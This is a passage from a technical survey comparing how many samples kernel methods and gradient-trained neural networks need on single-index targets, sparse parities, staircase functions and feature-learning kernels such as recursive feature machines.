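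| Perturbed weights and transformed labels | d^(s/2), at least d | d | d² | Special training procedure |
| Exhaustive search | d | d | d | Impractical computing time |

The entry d⁸ follows from the Hermite coefficients of z²e^(−z²). Degree four accounts for 16% of the variance, degree six for 24% and degree eight for 21%. KRR learns nothing beyond the mean until n reaches about d⁴, and 59% of the variance remains unexplained until n is near d⁸. A network that has found w\* from d² samples can fit all these degrees at once.

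For other targets the difference is small. A linear target has k = 1 and p = 1, and a kernel and a network both need about d samples. A ReLU neuron also has k = 1, and although its mass extends to arbitrarily high degrees, KRR's error falls to about 2% of the target's mean square once n is well above d². The network's advantage is largest when much of the target's mass lies at high degrees but its direction is easy to detect.

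### Several hidden directions

When a target depends on several hidden directions, a learner may be able to find some of them only after it has found others. For example, suppose the target is z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the projections of the input onto three orthogonal unit vectors. The label correlates with z₁, so the learner can find the first vector from that correlation. It can then compute z₁, subtract it from the label and divide the remaining degree-three term, z₁z₂z₃, by it. This leaves z₂z₃, which has degree two.

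Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) define the generative leap exponent for this process in *The Generative Leap*. At each stage, the learner may use any function of the label and the projections found so far. The leap at that stage is the lowest degree at which such a function correlates with a polynomial in the remaining directions. The exponent is the largest leap among the stages needed to recover the full hidden subspace. In the example, the leaps are 1 and 2. A leap of 1 cannot reveal z₂ or z₃, because changing the sign of both leaves the label unchanged.

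They prove that, for a fixed number of directions and leap exponent k, methods based on low-degree polynomials need about d^(k/2) samples, and at least d, and that an explicit algorithm succeeds with that many. The algorithm finds the subspace in stages from the eigenvectors of a matrix, without knowing the link. It also covers polynomials and deep ReLU networks that depend on a fixed number of directions. Polynomials have a leap exponent of at most 2, so about d samples suffice, compared with d³ for a kernel on the example above. The constant factor may depend strongly on the target.

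The algorithm does not use gradient descent, so this result shows how much structure efficient learners can exploit in principle, but not that networks exploit it. For networks trained by gradient descent on targets that depend on several directions, the 2022 guarantee requires about d² samples and the condition on H. Dandi and colleagues show that two steps can find directions with only about d samples, but they do not bound the test error.

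### Learning a direction in context

Language models can also learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their parameters. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares fixed and learned features in a simple model of this ability. Each prompt has its own hidden direction w\* and contains L labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input x₀. All prompts share a link function, and the inputs are uniform on the sphere.

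Both of their models use a linear attention layer, a simplified version of the component with which transformers combine information from different parts of the input. The feature learner applies it to the raw inputs, which gives

u = (1/L) Σᵢ yᵢ ⟨x₀, W xᵢ⟩,

and then applies a learned function of one variable to u. The kernel learner first replaces every input by a fixed list of polynomials and then applies attention, with no further function afterwards. Training fits the matrix W in both cases.

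If W is a multiple of the identity, u is the inner product of x₀ with the average of yᵢxᵢ. That average points towards w\* when the link has a nonzero linear part and L is well above d. The learned function maps the estimated projection to a prediction, fitting all degrees of the link at once. The kernel learner must estimate every polynomial coefficient separately, so it needs about d^k examples for the degree-k part. Gu and colleagues prove both statements in the limit of unlimited training prompts and tasks.

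The link (√3/2)z + (√2/4)(z² − 1) has three quarters of its mass at degree one and the rest at degree two. For this link, with L = 10d examples and large d, their formulas give an error of 0.14 for the feature learner and 0.34 for the kernel learner. As L/d grows further, the feature learner's error tends to zero, while the kernel learner's stays above 0.25 until L is comparable to d².

The kernel learner does better in some settings. With d = 32, only 24 training tasks and 1.2 million prompts, its error on the training tasks was 0.037, against 0.046 for the feature learner. On new tasks its error was higher, at 0.657 against 0.354. Longer prompts at test time always help the kernel learner, but they can hurt the feature learner, because its final function was fitted to the noise level of the training prompts. Gu and colleagues derive their predictions for finite training sets with the replica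 method, a non-rigorous technique from physics, and check them numerically.

This comparison favours the feature learner because it assumes a link with a linear part, which has information exponent 1. If the link were He₃, the average of yᵢxᵢ would tend to zero and this architecture would have no signal to learn from.

### Conditions on training, data and targets

Most of the network guarantees depend on training procedures that practitioners do not use. The 2022 theorem applies to a procedure that takes one step on the first layer, redraws the biases and then trains only the output weights. Dandi and colleagues keep the output weights fixed throughout. Lee and colleagues train the layers one after the other and give the neurons different polynomial activations. These choices prevent the features and the output weights from influencing each other during the search for w\*, because that interaction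 is hard to analyse. The ReLU simulations suggest that some of these choices are unnecessary, but none of the theorems covers ordinary joint training of both layers.

The exponents also depend on the input distribution. Suppose the inputs have mean m instead of zero, with ⟨w\*, m⟩ = δ. Expanding the target He₃(⟨w\*, x⟩) around the new mean gives a linear coefficient of 3δ², so its information exponent falls from 3 to 1 for every nonzero δ. A centred, rotationally symmetric input distribution contains no information about w\*, and even a small departure from it can make w\* easier to find. Knowing the distribution also matters for some methods, such as the eigenvector algorithms, which use Hermite polynomials chosen for Gaussian inputs.

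Links with a high generative exponent remain hard for gradient methods. For s = 8 in dimension 100, the best guarantee for networks requires around 10⁸ samples, although exhaustive search would need only a number proportional to the dimension. The SQ lower bound suggests that gradient training cannot do much better, but it does not prove this for training on actual samples. Without label noise, some efficient algorithms outside the SQ model find w\* for certain periodic links from fewer samples than the bound requires, much as Gaussian elimination does for parities.

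Even on these hard links, a network can need far fewer samples than a kernel. The lowest nonconstant part of the target has degree k ≥ s, so no rotationally invariant kernel beats a constant prediction until n is near d^s. For s ≥ 2, the network of Chen and colleagues finds the direction from about d^(s/2) samples.

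## Parities and compositional functions

On Gaussian inputs, a network can find the direction behind a single-index target because its first gradients already point slightly towards it. Sparse parities, the products of k out of d sign bits, provide a much weaker initial signal. When the inputs are uniformly random, any k − 1 of the relevant bits are independent of the label, so a learner gains no information about the label until it considers all k together. Gradient descent can still beat fixed-feature methods on such functions by a wide margin, but for large k it needs an early signal from either the input distribution or simpler terms in the target.

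### Parities on uniform inputs

In the first gradient step, a neuron with a random weight vector w of length one has its weight on coordinate j changed in proportion to the average of y xⱼ σ′(⟨w, x⟩). If j is a relevant bit, y xⱼ is the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits, and the average is the coefficient of that product in σ′(⟨w, x⟩). This coefficient is typically of order d^(−(k−1)/2), while the sampling error is of order 1/√n. The relevant bits can therefore be distinguished from sampling error in a single step only when n is of order d^(k−1), a factor of d fewer samples than a kernel needs. Transforming the label, which makes the cubic He₃ easy, doesn't help here because a parity label takes only two values, so every function of it has the form a + by.

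Other algorithms may not do much better once there is noise. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), researchers believe that learning k-bit parities takes d^(Ω(k)) computational steps even with very little noise. For parities of any size, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent with a little added noise cannot succeed in polynomial time, whatever the architecture and initialization.

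For small k, a network can still far outperform kernel methods. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons on uniform inputs and compared it with KRR using the tangent kernel of a depth-4 network. In the table, always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The fourth column gives the counting bound on the kernel's expected error, 1 − n/M, where M is the number of k-bit parities.

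| d | k | n | Kernel error at least | Kernel, measured | Network, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 0.00028 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.0056 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

The ratio between the two errors ranges from 16 to about three million, so the "four to six orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract fits only some of the rows. The researchers fixed the kernel's penalty in advance. Tuning it might have lowered some of the kernel errors, but the counting bound limits the possible reduction in every row except the second.

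Ganguli and Constantinescu also state that a two-layer network learns k-bit parities on uniform inputs from poly(d) · 2^(O(k)) samples. The main theorem they cite for this is a case study of two-bit parities. The statement would be surprising for large k, given the conjectured d^(Ω(k)) barrier for the noisy problem.

### Inputs that reveal the relevant bits

Gradient descent learns parities much more easily if the relevant bits sometimes agree. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) draw half of the inputs uniformly. In the other half, all k relevant bits share one random sign and the remaining bits are uniform. Because k is odd, the label equals the shared sign on this correlated half. Over the whole distribution, each relevant bit therefore has a correlation of 1/2 with the label, while the irrelevant bits have none.

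Training starts with paired neurons whose outputs cancel, so the network's initial output is zero and the first gradient of the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f̂), depends only on the averages of y xⱼ σ′. A weight penalty in the same step cancels the initial weights, leaving each neuron with only the gradient multiplied by its random output weight.

On the uniform half, this gradient is negligible for the irrelevant coordinates, again by Bessel's inequality. On the correlated half, the gradient for these coordinates is exactly zero for any neuron whose initial weights on the relevant bits sum to zero. Flipping all the relevant bits leaves such a neuron's input unchanged but reverses the label, so the two contributions cancel. With initial weights drawn at random from −1, 0 and 1, at least a fraction of order 1/√k of the neurons meet this condition.

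For a relevant coordinate, y xⱼ equals 1 throughout the correlated half. The gradient is therefore large, and nearly the same for all k relevant bits. After one step, each of these neurons computes approximately

σ(τ s + b), where s is the sum of the relevant bits,

with its own random slope τ. The sum s takes only k + 1 values, and the parity alternates between 1 and −1 from each value to the next. Neurons with different slopes can be combined into this zigzag. From here on, gradient descent mainly has to fit the output weights, which is a convex problem, and with small steps the first layer hardly moves.

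The theorem assumes exact gradients over the whole distribution, so it gives no sample size. It is also very asymptotic, because the guaranteed error contains terms of order k⁸/√N and Nk/√d, which are small only when N is well above k¹⁶ and d is well above k³⁴. For three bits, this requires a dimension above 10¹⁶, ignoring constants.

For fixed features, Daniely and Malach prove that if N features take values between −1 and 1 and the coefficient vector has length at most B, then on some k-bit parity the hinge loss is at least

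1/2 − √N B / (2^k √2),

provided k ≤ d/16. Predicting zero has a loss of 1. A small loss therefore requires N or B to be exponential in k, and since k may grow like a small power of d, this exceeds every polynomial in d. With squared loss, counting parities on the uniform half gives a similar result without a limit on B. The average squared error over all k-bit parities is at least half of 1 − N divided by their number.

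In this example, one can identify the relevant bits from the inputs alone, because any two relevant bits have a correlation of 1/2 and all other pairs are uncorrelated. The separation applies to features chosen before seeing the inputs, and a method that first inspected the correlations could build suitable features.

Daniely and Malach also ran an experiment without this help, in which models had to classify the sum of a strip of handwritten MNIST digits as even or odd. With one digit, a ReLU network with 512 neurons was only slightly more accurate than NT and two kinds of random-feature models of the same width. With three digits, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, while the others were barely better than chance.

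### Staircase functions

The early signal can also come from the target itself. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three unknown bits z₁, z₂ and z₃ among d uniform ones:

z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

Any fixed-feature method needs on the order of d³ samples to learn either function. A wide two-layer network trained outside the lazy regime, with the 1/N prefactor and gradient descent that uses each sample once, learns the second function but not the first from on the order of d samples.

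Suppose that a neuron's weights on the relevant bits start at zero, which is nearly true for random weights in high dimension. Then σ′ is constant, and the gradient on each weight wⱼ is proportional to the average of y zⱼ. For the second function, this average is nonzero only for j = 1, so w₁ grows first. Once it has grown, σ′(w₁z₁) can be written as a + b z₁, and the gradient on w₂ contains the average of (z₁z₂) · z₂ · b z₁, which is b. After w₂ has grown, σ′ contains a multiple of z₁z₂, so the term z₁z₂z₃ produces a gradient on w₃. For the plain product z₁z₂z₃, every gradient is zero at the start, so the weights stay at zero in this limit.

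Abbe and colleagues turn this into a general condition. A function has the merged-staircase property if one can order its monomials so that each contains at most one bit that no earlier monomial contains. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has this property because its last term contains no new bit. The function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ lacks it because z₃ and z₄ first appear in the same monomial.

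They prove that the property is necessary for learning from order d samples in their setting, and nearly sufficient. Training fails on some symmetric functions that have the property, but for a given set of monomials with the property, it succeeds for almost every choice of coefficients. If the number of bits in the staircase grows slowly with d, the network needs only polynomially many samples, while every fixed-feature method needs a number that grows faster than any polynomial in d.

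In 2023 the same three researchers extended the idea to functions whose monomials introduce several new bits at once. They called the largest number introduced at once the function's leap, and conjectured that gradient descent runs in time about d^(max(leap, 2)). The function z₁z₂z₃ has leap 3, and a staircase has leap 1.

### A residual network that builds on its first layer

An earlier separation relies on similar help. In *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2019) consider targets with several outputs, of the form

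H(x) = F(x) + α G(F(x)).

F is a simple function that makes up most of the target, G is a more complicated function applied to the values of F, and α is a small number. The learner is a three-layer residual network whose second hidden layer receives the output of the first. A skip connection also adds that output to the final result.

In their hard example, the inputs are uniform sign vectors, F returns k unknown bits of the input, and G returns the product of those k bits in every output. The i-th output is the i-th relevant bit plus α times a k-bit parity. Learning F and ignoring the parity leaves a total squared error of kα². Even with one thousandth as many samples as there are k-bit parities, any kernel method has an error above α²/16 on at least 99% of the targets. The proof is by dimension counting, as for plain parities.

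The residual network, trained by stochastic gradient descent on about k²d/α⁸ samples, reaches an error of order α⁴, up to logarithms and a factor exponential in k. For fixed k and α of order d^(−0.1), it reaches an error of α^3.9 with about d^1.8 samples, while a kernel's error stays above α²/16 even with as many as d^(0.9k) samples. These figures describe very large d. If α is exactly d^(−0.1), α^3.9 is below α²/16 only when d exceeds about two million.

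The network has an advantage because it learns in stages. Its first layer learns F, with an error of about α, because F dominates the labels. The second layer then only has to learn G as a function of k numbers, whereas a kernel must distinguish between all possible products of k bits at once. Allen-Zhu and Li stress that both layers train at the same time. If the first layer were trained alone and then frozen, the second layer might be unable to correct its error. In their follow-up work, longer joint training also improves the first layer and can make the error arbitrarily small.

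They tested the idea with 30 bits and 15 outputs. F returned the products of 15 separate pairs of bits, G multiplied four of these products together, and α was 0.3. The composite term is therefore a parity of eight of the 30 bits, and there are 5,852,925 such parities. They used 500 samples when training all layers and 1,000 when training only the hidden layers. In both cases, only the residual network learned any of this term. The kernels failed, as did fully connected networks with two or three layers, for which the paper has no theorem.

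In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li multiplied the simple part, F, by a factor β between 0 and 1. When β was about α or smaller, the residual network could no longer learn the composite term in practice, because the simple part was too weak to build on.

### How small the kernel's advantage can be

In the residual-network example, a kernel can learn F, which is most of the target. On the distribution of Daniely and Malach, a linear predictor can be correct on the whole correlated half. Perhaps gradient descent only amplifies an advantage that the tangent kernel already has. Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, worked out how large that advantage must be. They use half the squared error, so predicting zero on labels ±1 has a loss of 1/2, and they call the improvement over 1/2 the edge. In all the earlier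 separations they surveyed, kernels could achieve an edge of at least 0.1.

(The survey also found a mismatch in the single-neuron result of Yehudai and Shamir. Their lower bound needs a neuron with a bias, whereas the guarantees for gradient descent that it relied on covered only neurons without one.)

Suppose that the model's output is zero at initialization, that its gradients and outputs have size at most C, and that gradient descent receives gradients with an error of up to τ. If training reliably beats the zero predictor, the tangent kernel at initialization has an edge of at least

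τ² / (2C²).

The proof first shows that the true gradient at the start has length at least τ. If it were smaller, zero would be an acceptable estimate of the gradient at every step, and training would never change the parameters. Moving the linearized model a distance t against the gradient lowers the loss by at least tτ − t²C²/2, and setting t = τ/C² gives the bound, τ²/(2C²). Averaging over m samples gives an error τ of about C/√m, so the guaranteed edge is only about 1/(2m), or 0.00005 with 10,000 samples.

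Malach and colleagues show that the edge can be this small, up to a square root. Their inputs are uniform with probability 1 − ρ, and otherwise consist of independent bits with mean 1/2. The label y is a k-bit parity. On the biased inputs, the average of y xⱼ is 2^(−(k−1)) for a relevant bit and 2^(−(k+1)) for an irrelevant one, so the relevant weights grow four times as much in the first step. Their network has a fixed module that outputs the parity of all bits whose weights exceed a threshold, so one gradient step brings the loss to zero.

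By contrast, for any kernel with p features, there is a k-bit parity on which the edge is at most ρ/2 + p/(2N), where N is the number of k-bit parities. When k = log₂ d, the required gradient accuracy is still polynomial in d, but no kernel with polynomially many features can guarantee an edge of more than about ρ/2. Here ρ can be any inverse power of d.

A module that computes parities gives a model a lot of help, so Malach and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 neurons on parities of seven out of 128 input bits. The network learned the parity when some inputs were biased. There are 94.5 billion such parities, so a kernel with as many features as the network has parameters gets practically no edge beyond ρ/2.

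The guarantee of a kernel edge no longer holds if the network's initial output is not zero. In another example, a fraction 1 − ρ of the inputs are uniform and labeled by a parity of any size. The rest are a single repeated string, with 1 at the relevant positions and −1 elsewhere, and have random labels. No single bit correlates with the labels, so the model's tangent kernel has an edge of exactly zero. But the model initially outputs −1 on every input, so its first gradient depends on the average input, which is ρ at the relevant positions and −ρ elsewhere. One gradient step identifies the relevant bits and reduces the loss to at most ρ.

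No polynomial-size kernel chosen before seeing the inputs can guarantee an edge above 2^(−Ω(d)) on this problem. Gradient descent on a polynomial-size network that starts at zero output cannot either, at least with gradients of polynomial accuracy. As in Daniely and Malach's example, the input distribution reveals which bits are relevant. Malach and colleagues prove that if the kernel may depend on that distribution, some kernel again has an edge at least polynomial in the gradient accuracy and the number of steps.

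### A sawtooth in one dimension

In all these examples, kernels perform poorly because high-dimensional inputs have many possible sets of relevant bits. Composition can also make a function hard for kernels when the input is a single number. The tent function rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying it L times gives a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) peaks, which a network with L layers of two ReLU neurons represents exactly.

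Ganguli and Constantinescu study this sawtooth with inputs on a circle, where the eigenfunctions of the tangent kernel are sines and cosines. The eigenvalue at frequency m is of order D²/m² for a network of depth D, so depth changes the constant but not the rate of decay. They confirm this rate numerically for depths from 2 to 10. The sawtooth's main frequency is of order 2^L, so its squared norm in the kernel's function space is of order 4^L/D². They conclude that KRR needs Ω(4^L) samples for a fixed accuracy and kernel depth.

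For comparison, they bound the error of the best possible method on all networks with L layers, bounded width and bounded weights. For the class that contains the sawtooth, about L⁴ samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. At L = 12, 4^L is about 17 million and L⁴ is about 21,000.

The exponent in the kernel bound is doubtful. The proof takes a worst-case bound over all functions with the sawtooth's norm and applies it to the sawtooth itself, which may be easier than the worst case. Functions with a small norm in this space have small derivatives on average, so KRR with little penalty roughly joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. The sawtooth has on the order of 2^L straight pieces, so a fixed number of samples per piece should be enough for a fixed accuracy. This suggests that KRR needs on the order of 2^L samples instead of 4^L. The gap to L⁴ would still be exponential,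 but 2^L does not overtake L⁴ until L = 16.

The gap requires high frequency. Ganguli and Constantinescu found that on cosines with one to five half-periods over the interval, the kernel did about as well as a wide two-layer network on small samples. With 5,000 samples, the kernel's error was around 10⁻¹¹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the network.

The polynomial rate for the sawtooth also assumes a method that finds the best-fitting network in the class, and gradient descent did not find it. For L ≥ 5, every configuration the researchers tried had a final test error of about 1/12, the same as predicting the mean everywhere. They varied depth and width, added residual connections and layer normalization, and used several optimizers. They therefore compared trained networks with kernels on sparse parities instead.

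## Kernel methods that learn their features

The lower bounds for kernel methods assume that the learner fixes the kernel before seeing any labels, so they do not apply to kernels that depend on the labels. Such kernels can fit low-dimensional targets from far fewer samples than a fixed kernel needs, without a neural network.

### The average gradient outer product

One way to adapt a kernel is to rescale the inputs. For a d × d matrix M with no negative eigenvalues, let

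K_M(x, x′) = h(xᵀMx′/d).

With M = I, this is an ordinary rotationally invariant kernel. If M has large eigenvalues in the directions the target depends on, this is equivalent to increasing the data's variance in those directions, which makes the target easier for KRR to learn.

The gradient of the target reveals these directions. Suppose f(x) = g(Ux), where the r orthonormal rows of U span the hidden directions. By the chain rule, the gradient ∇f(x) lies in the hidden subspace at every x. The learner doesn't know f, but it can fit a predictor f̂ and compute

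M̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f̂(xᵢ) ∇f̂(xᵢ)ᵀ.

This d × d matrix is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the predictions vary most. Statisticians have used average gradients to reduce dimension since at least 1989. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) used this idea in the recursive feature machine (RFM), which fits KRR with the kernel K_M, replaces M with M̂, and repeats. *xRFM* (2025) applies the method to tabular data and compares it to a supervised form of principal component analysis.

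The 2022 paper arrived at the AGOP by studying neural networks. For a layer with weight matrix W in a trained network, WᵀW is approximately proportional to the AGOP of the network with respect to that layer's input.

### A target that depends on one coordinate

Take standard Gaussian inputs in dimension 100 and the target

f(x) = x₁ + (x₁³ − 3x₁)/√6,

which has equal mass at degrees one and three. Suppose we have 500 noiseless samples and use the exponential kernel with no penalty. The standard formulas for KRR then give the following rough estimates.

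The first fit is about 0.85x₁, plus stray linear terms in the other 99 coordinates with coefficients of about ±0.04. It recovers almost none of the cubic part, so its error is more than half of the target's mass. But its gradient already points mostly along the first axis, so the first diagonal entry of M̂ is about 0.7 and the others are a few thousandths.

Since the relevant direction is a coordinate axis, we can keep only the diagonal of M̂ and use it to weight the coordinates. Zhu, Davis and colleagues analyse this version in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025). They add a small constant to every weight, so that a coordinate wrongly given almost no weight can regain it in a later fit, and rescale the weights to sum to d. They also draw fresh samples for each fit. With a constant of 0.01, the first coordinate in the example gets a weight of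 about 36 and the others about 0.64 each.

The new weight multiplies the kernel's eigenvalue for the cubic part by 36³, or about 47,000. KRR recovers a component when n times the component's eigenvalue is well above the kernel's built-in penalty, which is of order one here. For the cubic part, this product rises from 0.0005 to about 23, so the second fit recovers most of that part. The two fits use 1,000 samples in total, whereas a fixed rotationally invariant kernel needs about 150,000 to recover 90% of the cubic part.

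This works only because the first fit captured some dependence on x₁. For Gaussian inputs and n between d and d^1.5, Zhu and colleagues prove that the weights approach those computed from the linear part of the target alone. If the target were just x₁³ − 3x₁, its linear part would be zero, and all 100 weights would be similar.

### Sparse functions

For uniform sign vectors, Zhu and colleagues prove that repeated reweighting learns whole staircases, such as

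x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The first fit finds x₁ and x₂. Once these have large weights, multiplying a term by them barely lowers its eigenvalue, so x₁x₂x₃ becomes about as easy to learn as x₃ alone. The next fit therefore finds x₃, and a later one finds x₄.

In general, the number of samples depends on the leap k, the largest number of new bits that the target introduces at once. A constant number of rounds with slightly more than d^(k−1/2) samples each is enough. When n is below d^k, KRR recovers a fraction of about n/d^k of a degree-k term, which gives the relevant coordinates weights of about (n/d^k)². Irrelevant coordinates get weights of order 1/d, so the relevant weights are larger once n exceeds d^(k−1/2). Even a three-bit parity, which has leap 3, takes about d^2.5 samples instead of the d³ that a fixed kernel needs.

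At leap one, the method needs only a little more than √d samples, fewer than the number of coordinates, d, because it assumes that the relevant directions are coordinate axes. According to Zhu and colleagues, online gradient descent on a network needs about √d times more samples than this method at leap one and about √d times fewer at higher leaps.

In an experiment with the staircase above and d = 500, the method identified all four relevant coordinates with about 270 samples per fit. It also had a lower test error than fully connected networks with the best of many widths, depths and learning rates. When the researchers instead computed the labels from randomly chosen pixels of CIFAR-10 images, the method and the networks performed similarly.

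### Hidden directions that are not coordinate axes

If the hidden direction is not a coordinate axis, the learner needs the full matrix M̂, whose many small errors can add up. In the 100-dimensional example, the 99 stray coefficients have a combined length of about 0.4, so the leading eigenvector of M̂ is roughly 25 degrees from the first axis. This angle shrinks like √(d/n).

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, give a guarantee for this case. The inputs are uniform sign vectors, and the target g(Ux) is a polynomial whose degree and number of hidden directions r stay fixed as d grows. They fit KRR with a smooth inner-product kernel to n = d^(p+δ) samples, where p is a whole number and δ is between 0 and 1. Two further conditions are needed:

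- The part of the target up to degree p must vary in all r hidden directions.
- The hidden directions must be spread over many coordinates. For a single direction w, no squared entry of w may be larger than about d^(−1/2+δ/4).

The r leading eigenvectors of M̂ then recover the hidden subspace, with an error that tends to zero.

The sample size needed to find the directions therefore depends on the lowest degree that reveals all of them, which can be lower than the degree of the target. For z + He₄(z)/√24 with z = ⟨w, x⟩, the linear part reveals w, so d^(1+δ) samples are enough to find it, while fitting the whole target with the original kernel takes about d⁴. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, the linear part reveals only z₁, and a single AGOP finds the other two directions only with more than d³ samples.

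The second condition excludes targets that depend on one coordinate. Such targets are all linear on sign vectors, because x₁³ = x₁. The condition may be stricter than necessary, since recovery also worked in experiments where each hidden direction involved only about four of 100 coordinates.

In experiments with d = 100, Zhu and colleagues found that the subspace error became small while the test error was still large, and that further rounds of RFM reduced both. They prove that one update stretches the hidden directions relative to the rest, but they only conjecture that the next fit captures higher-degree parts of the target. A learner could instead project fresh inputs onto the r leading eigenvectors and fit g in r dimensions, where the number of samples needed does not grow like a power of d.

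### What repeated updates do

For linear targets, theorists can follow RFM through every round. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, study labels y = Ex + noise with several outputs, where the matrix E has low rank and the input coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance. With unlimited data, the first update finds the relevant subspace exactly, and later updates only change the weights within it. If a direction has singular value s in E, its fitted strength moves from q to

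s √(q² + ε) / (√(q² + ε) + λ),

where λ is the ridge penalty and ε is a small safeguard.

With λ = 0.5, ε = 0.0001 and two directions with singular values 2 and 0.2, the first fit shrinks both values by a third, to 1.33 and 0.13. The next fit gives 1.45 and 0.04, and in the limit the values are 1.5 and almost zero. Repeated ridge fits keep the strong direction and nearly remove the weak one. The limit minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the singular values, which favours predictors that use few directions. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of their squares, which shrinks the singular values without removing any.

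With n samples, the error in the feature matrix is of order √(d/n) at every round, even though all rounds reuse the same data. This suggests that reusing data need not cause errors to build up, a risk that the theorem on sparse functions avoids by drawing fresh samples. The result does not show an advantage over fixed kernels, because they also learn linear targets easily.

### Choosing the kernel and the predictor together

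Another approach is to treat the kernel's parameters as part of the regression problem. Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2025), in *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning*, minimize

E[(Y − f(β ∘ X))²] + λ‖f‖²

over both f and the weight vector β, where β ∘ X multiplies each coordinate of X by its weight. If the irrelevant coordinates are independent of the relevant ones and λ is small, every global minimum gives nonzero weight to exactly the relevant coordinates.

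The objective is not convex, so an algorithm may stop at another stationary point, where the gradient is zero or its equivalent for nonsmooth kernels holds. If the irrelevant coordinates are Gaussian, any stationary point with some predictive power still gives them zero weight. Whether it includes the relevant ones depends on the kernel. Suppose Y has mean zero and all weights start at zero, and let (X′, Y′) be an independent copy of (X, Y). With a Gaussian kernel, the leading effect of giving coordinate j a small weight is proportional to

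E[Y Y′ (Xⱼ − Xⱼ′)²] = −2 (E[Y Xⱼ])².

This expectation is zero for Y = X₁² − 1 with Gaussian X₁, so the all-zero starting point is stationary. A Laplace kernel based on the sum of absolute coordinate differences replaces the square with |Xⱼ − Xⱼ′|, which makes the expectation nonzero whenever the mean of Y depends on Xⱼ in any way. Neither kernel detects a pure interaction such as X₁X₂ from zero weights, but once one of the two coordinates has nonzero weight, the Laplace kernel detects the other. These results assume unlimited data and do not cover a training algorithm.

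Huang, Labarrière and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression*, learn a linear map to r dimensions inside the kernel. They prove that for a multi-index target the required sample size grows only polynomially with d, though it can be exponential in the ratio of r to the target's smoothness. This guarantee applies to the global minimum, but they prove only that their algorithms reach a critical point.

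### Bach's convex networks

Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, avoids the non-convex objective by changing the norm. Write a function as an average over infinitely many neurons,

f(x) = ∫ p(v) σ(⟨v, x⟩) dτ(v),

where τ is the uniform distribution over unit vectors v and an extra constant input supplies the bias. The squared kernel norm of f is the smallest possible value of ∫ p² dτ. Bach replaces it with the smallest value of ∫ |p| dτ, also allowing p to concentrate on single neurons.

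To represent a single neuron, p must be concentrated near one vector. If p has height 1/s on a patch covering a fraction s of the sphere, then ∫ |p| dτ is 1, but ∫ p² dτ is 1/s, which grows without limit as the patch shrinks. A single neuron therefore has norm at most one in Bach's space, but generally does not belong to the kernel's function space.

With n training points, some minimizer uses at most n neurons, much as in the representer theorem. But these neurons depend on the labels, while the n functions of a fixed kernel do not.

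The method therefore adapts to hidden directions. For Lipschitz targets that depend on only r directions of the input, Bach bounds the excess error by a multiple of √d · n^(−1/(r+3)), up to a logarithmic factor, for any distribution of bounded inputs. With r = 1, halving this bound takes about 16 times as much data, whatever the input dimension d. Without this structure, the exponent is −1/(d+3), so halving the bound in dimension 100 takes about 2¹⁰³ times as much data.

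The difficulty is computational. The problem is convex, and a standard algorithm solves it by adding one neuron at a time, each time choosing the v that maximizes

|Σᵢ gᵢ σ(⟨v, xᵢ⟩)|,

where the gᵢ measure the current errors. For step functions and ReLUs, this search is NP-hard, even up to a constant factor. Bach tried several convex relaxations, but they ran in polynomial time only at the price of a sample size exponential in d. Drawing candidate neurons at random beforehand does not help either, since this generally requires exponentially many of them. Bach left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves the statistical guarantee. NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, so it does not conflict with the efficient methods that exist for Gaussian or sign-vector data.

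### Fixed and learned features

The lower bounds apply to models with fixed features, whether those models are kernels or networks. A network of any depth is subject to them if it stays in the lazy regime. RFM is not, because it learns its features, even though each round is an ordinary kernel regression. A fixed kernel's poor result on a task is therefore not evidence that the task needs a neural network.

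The bounds still limit the first round of RFM, so with d^(1+δ) samples of the target He₃(⟨w, x⟩), the first AGOP contains no information about w. Transforming the labels can remove this limit, as it does for gradient-trained networks. Without label noise, y³ is a polynomial of degree nine in ⟨w, x⟩ with a nonzero linear part. The 2026 theorem therefore implies that KRR fitted to y³ reveals w from d^(1+δ) samples, provided w is spread over enough coordinates. The linear part makes up less than 1% of the squared norm of y³, so the constant factor in the sample size is large.

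## Does the gap survive when the data distribution is arbitrary?

Every proof so far that a trained network beats fixed features assumes a particular input distribution, such as Gaussian vectors or random signs. The choice matters in Daniely and Malach's proof, for example, where the network finds the relevant bits of a parity because half of the inputs reveal them. The trained network's advantage might disappear if the input distribution were arbitrary.

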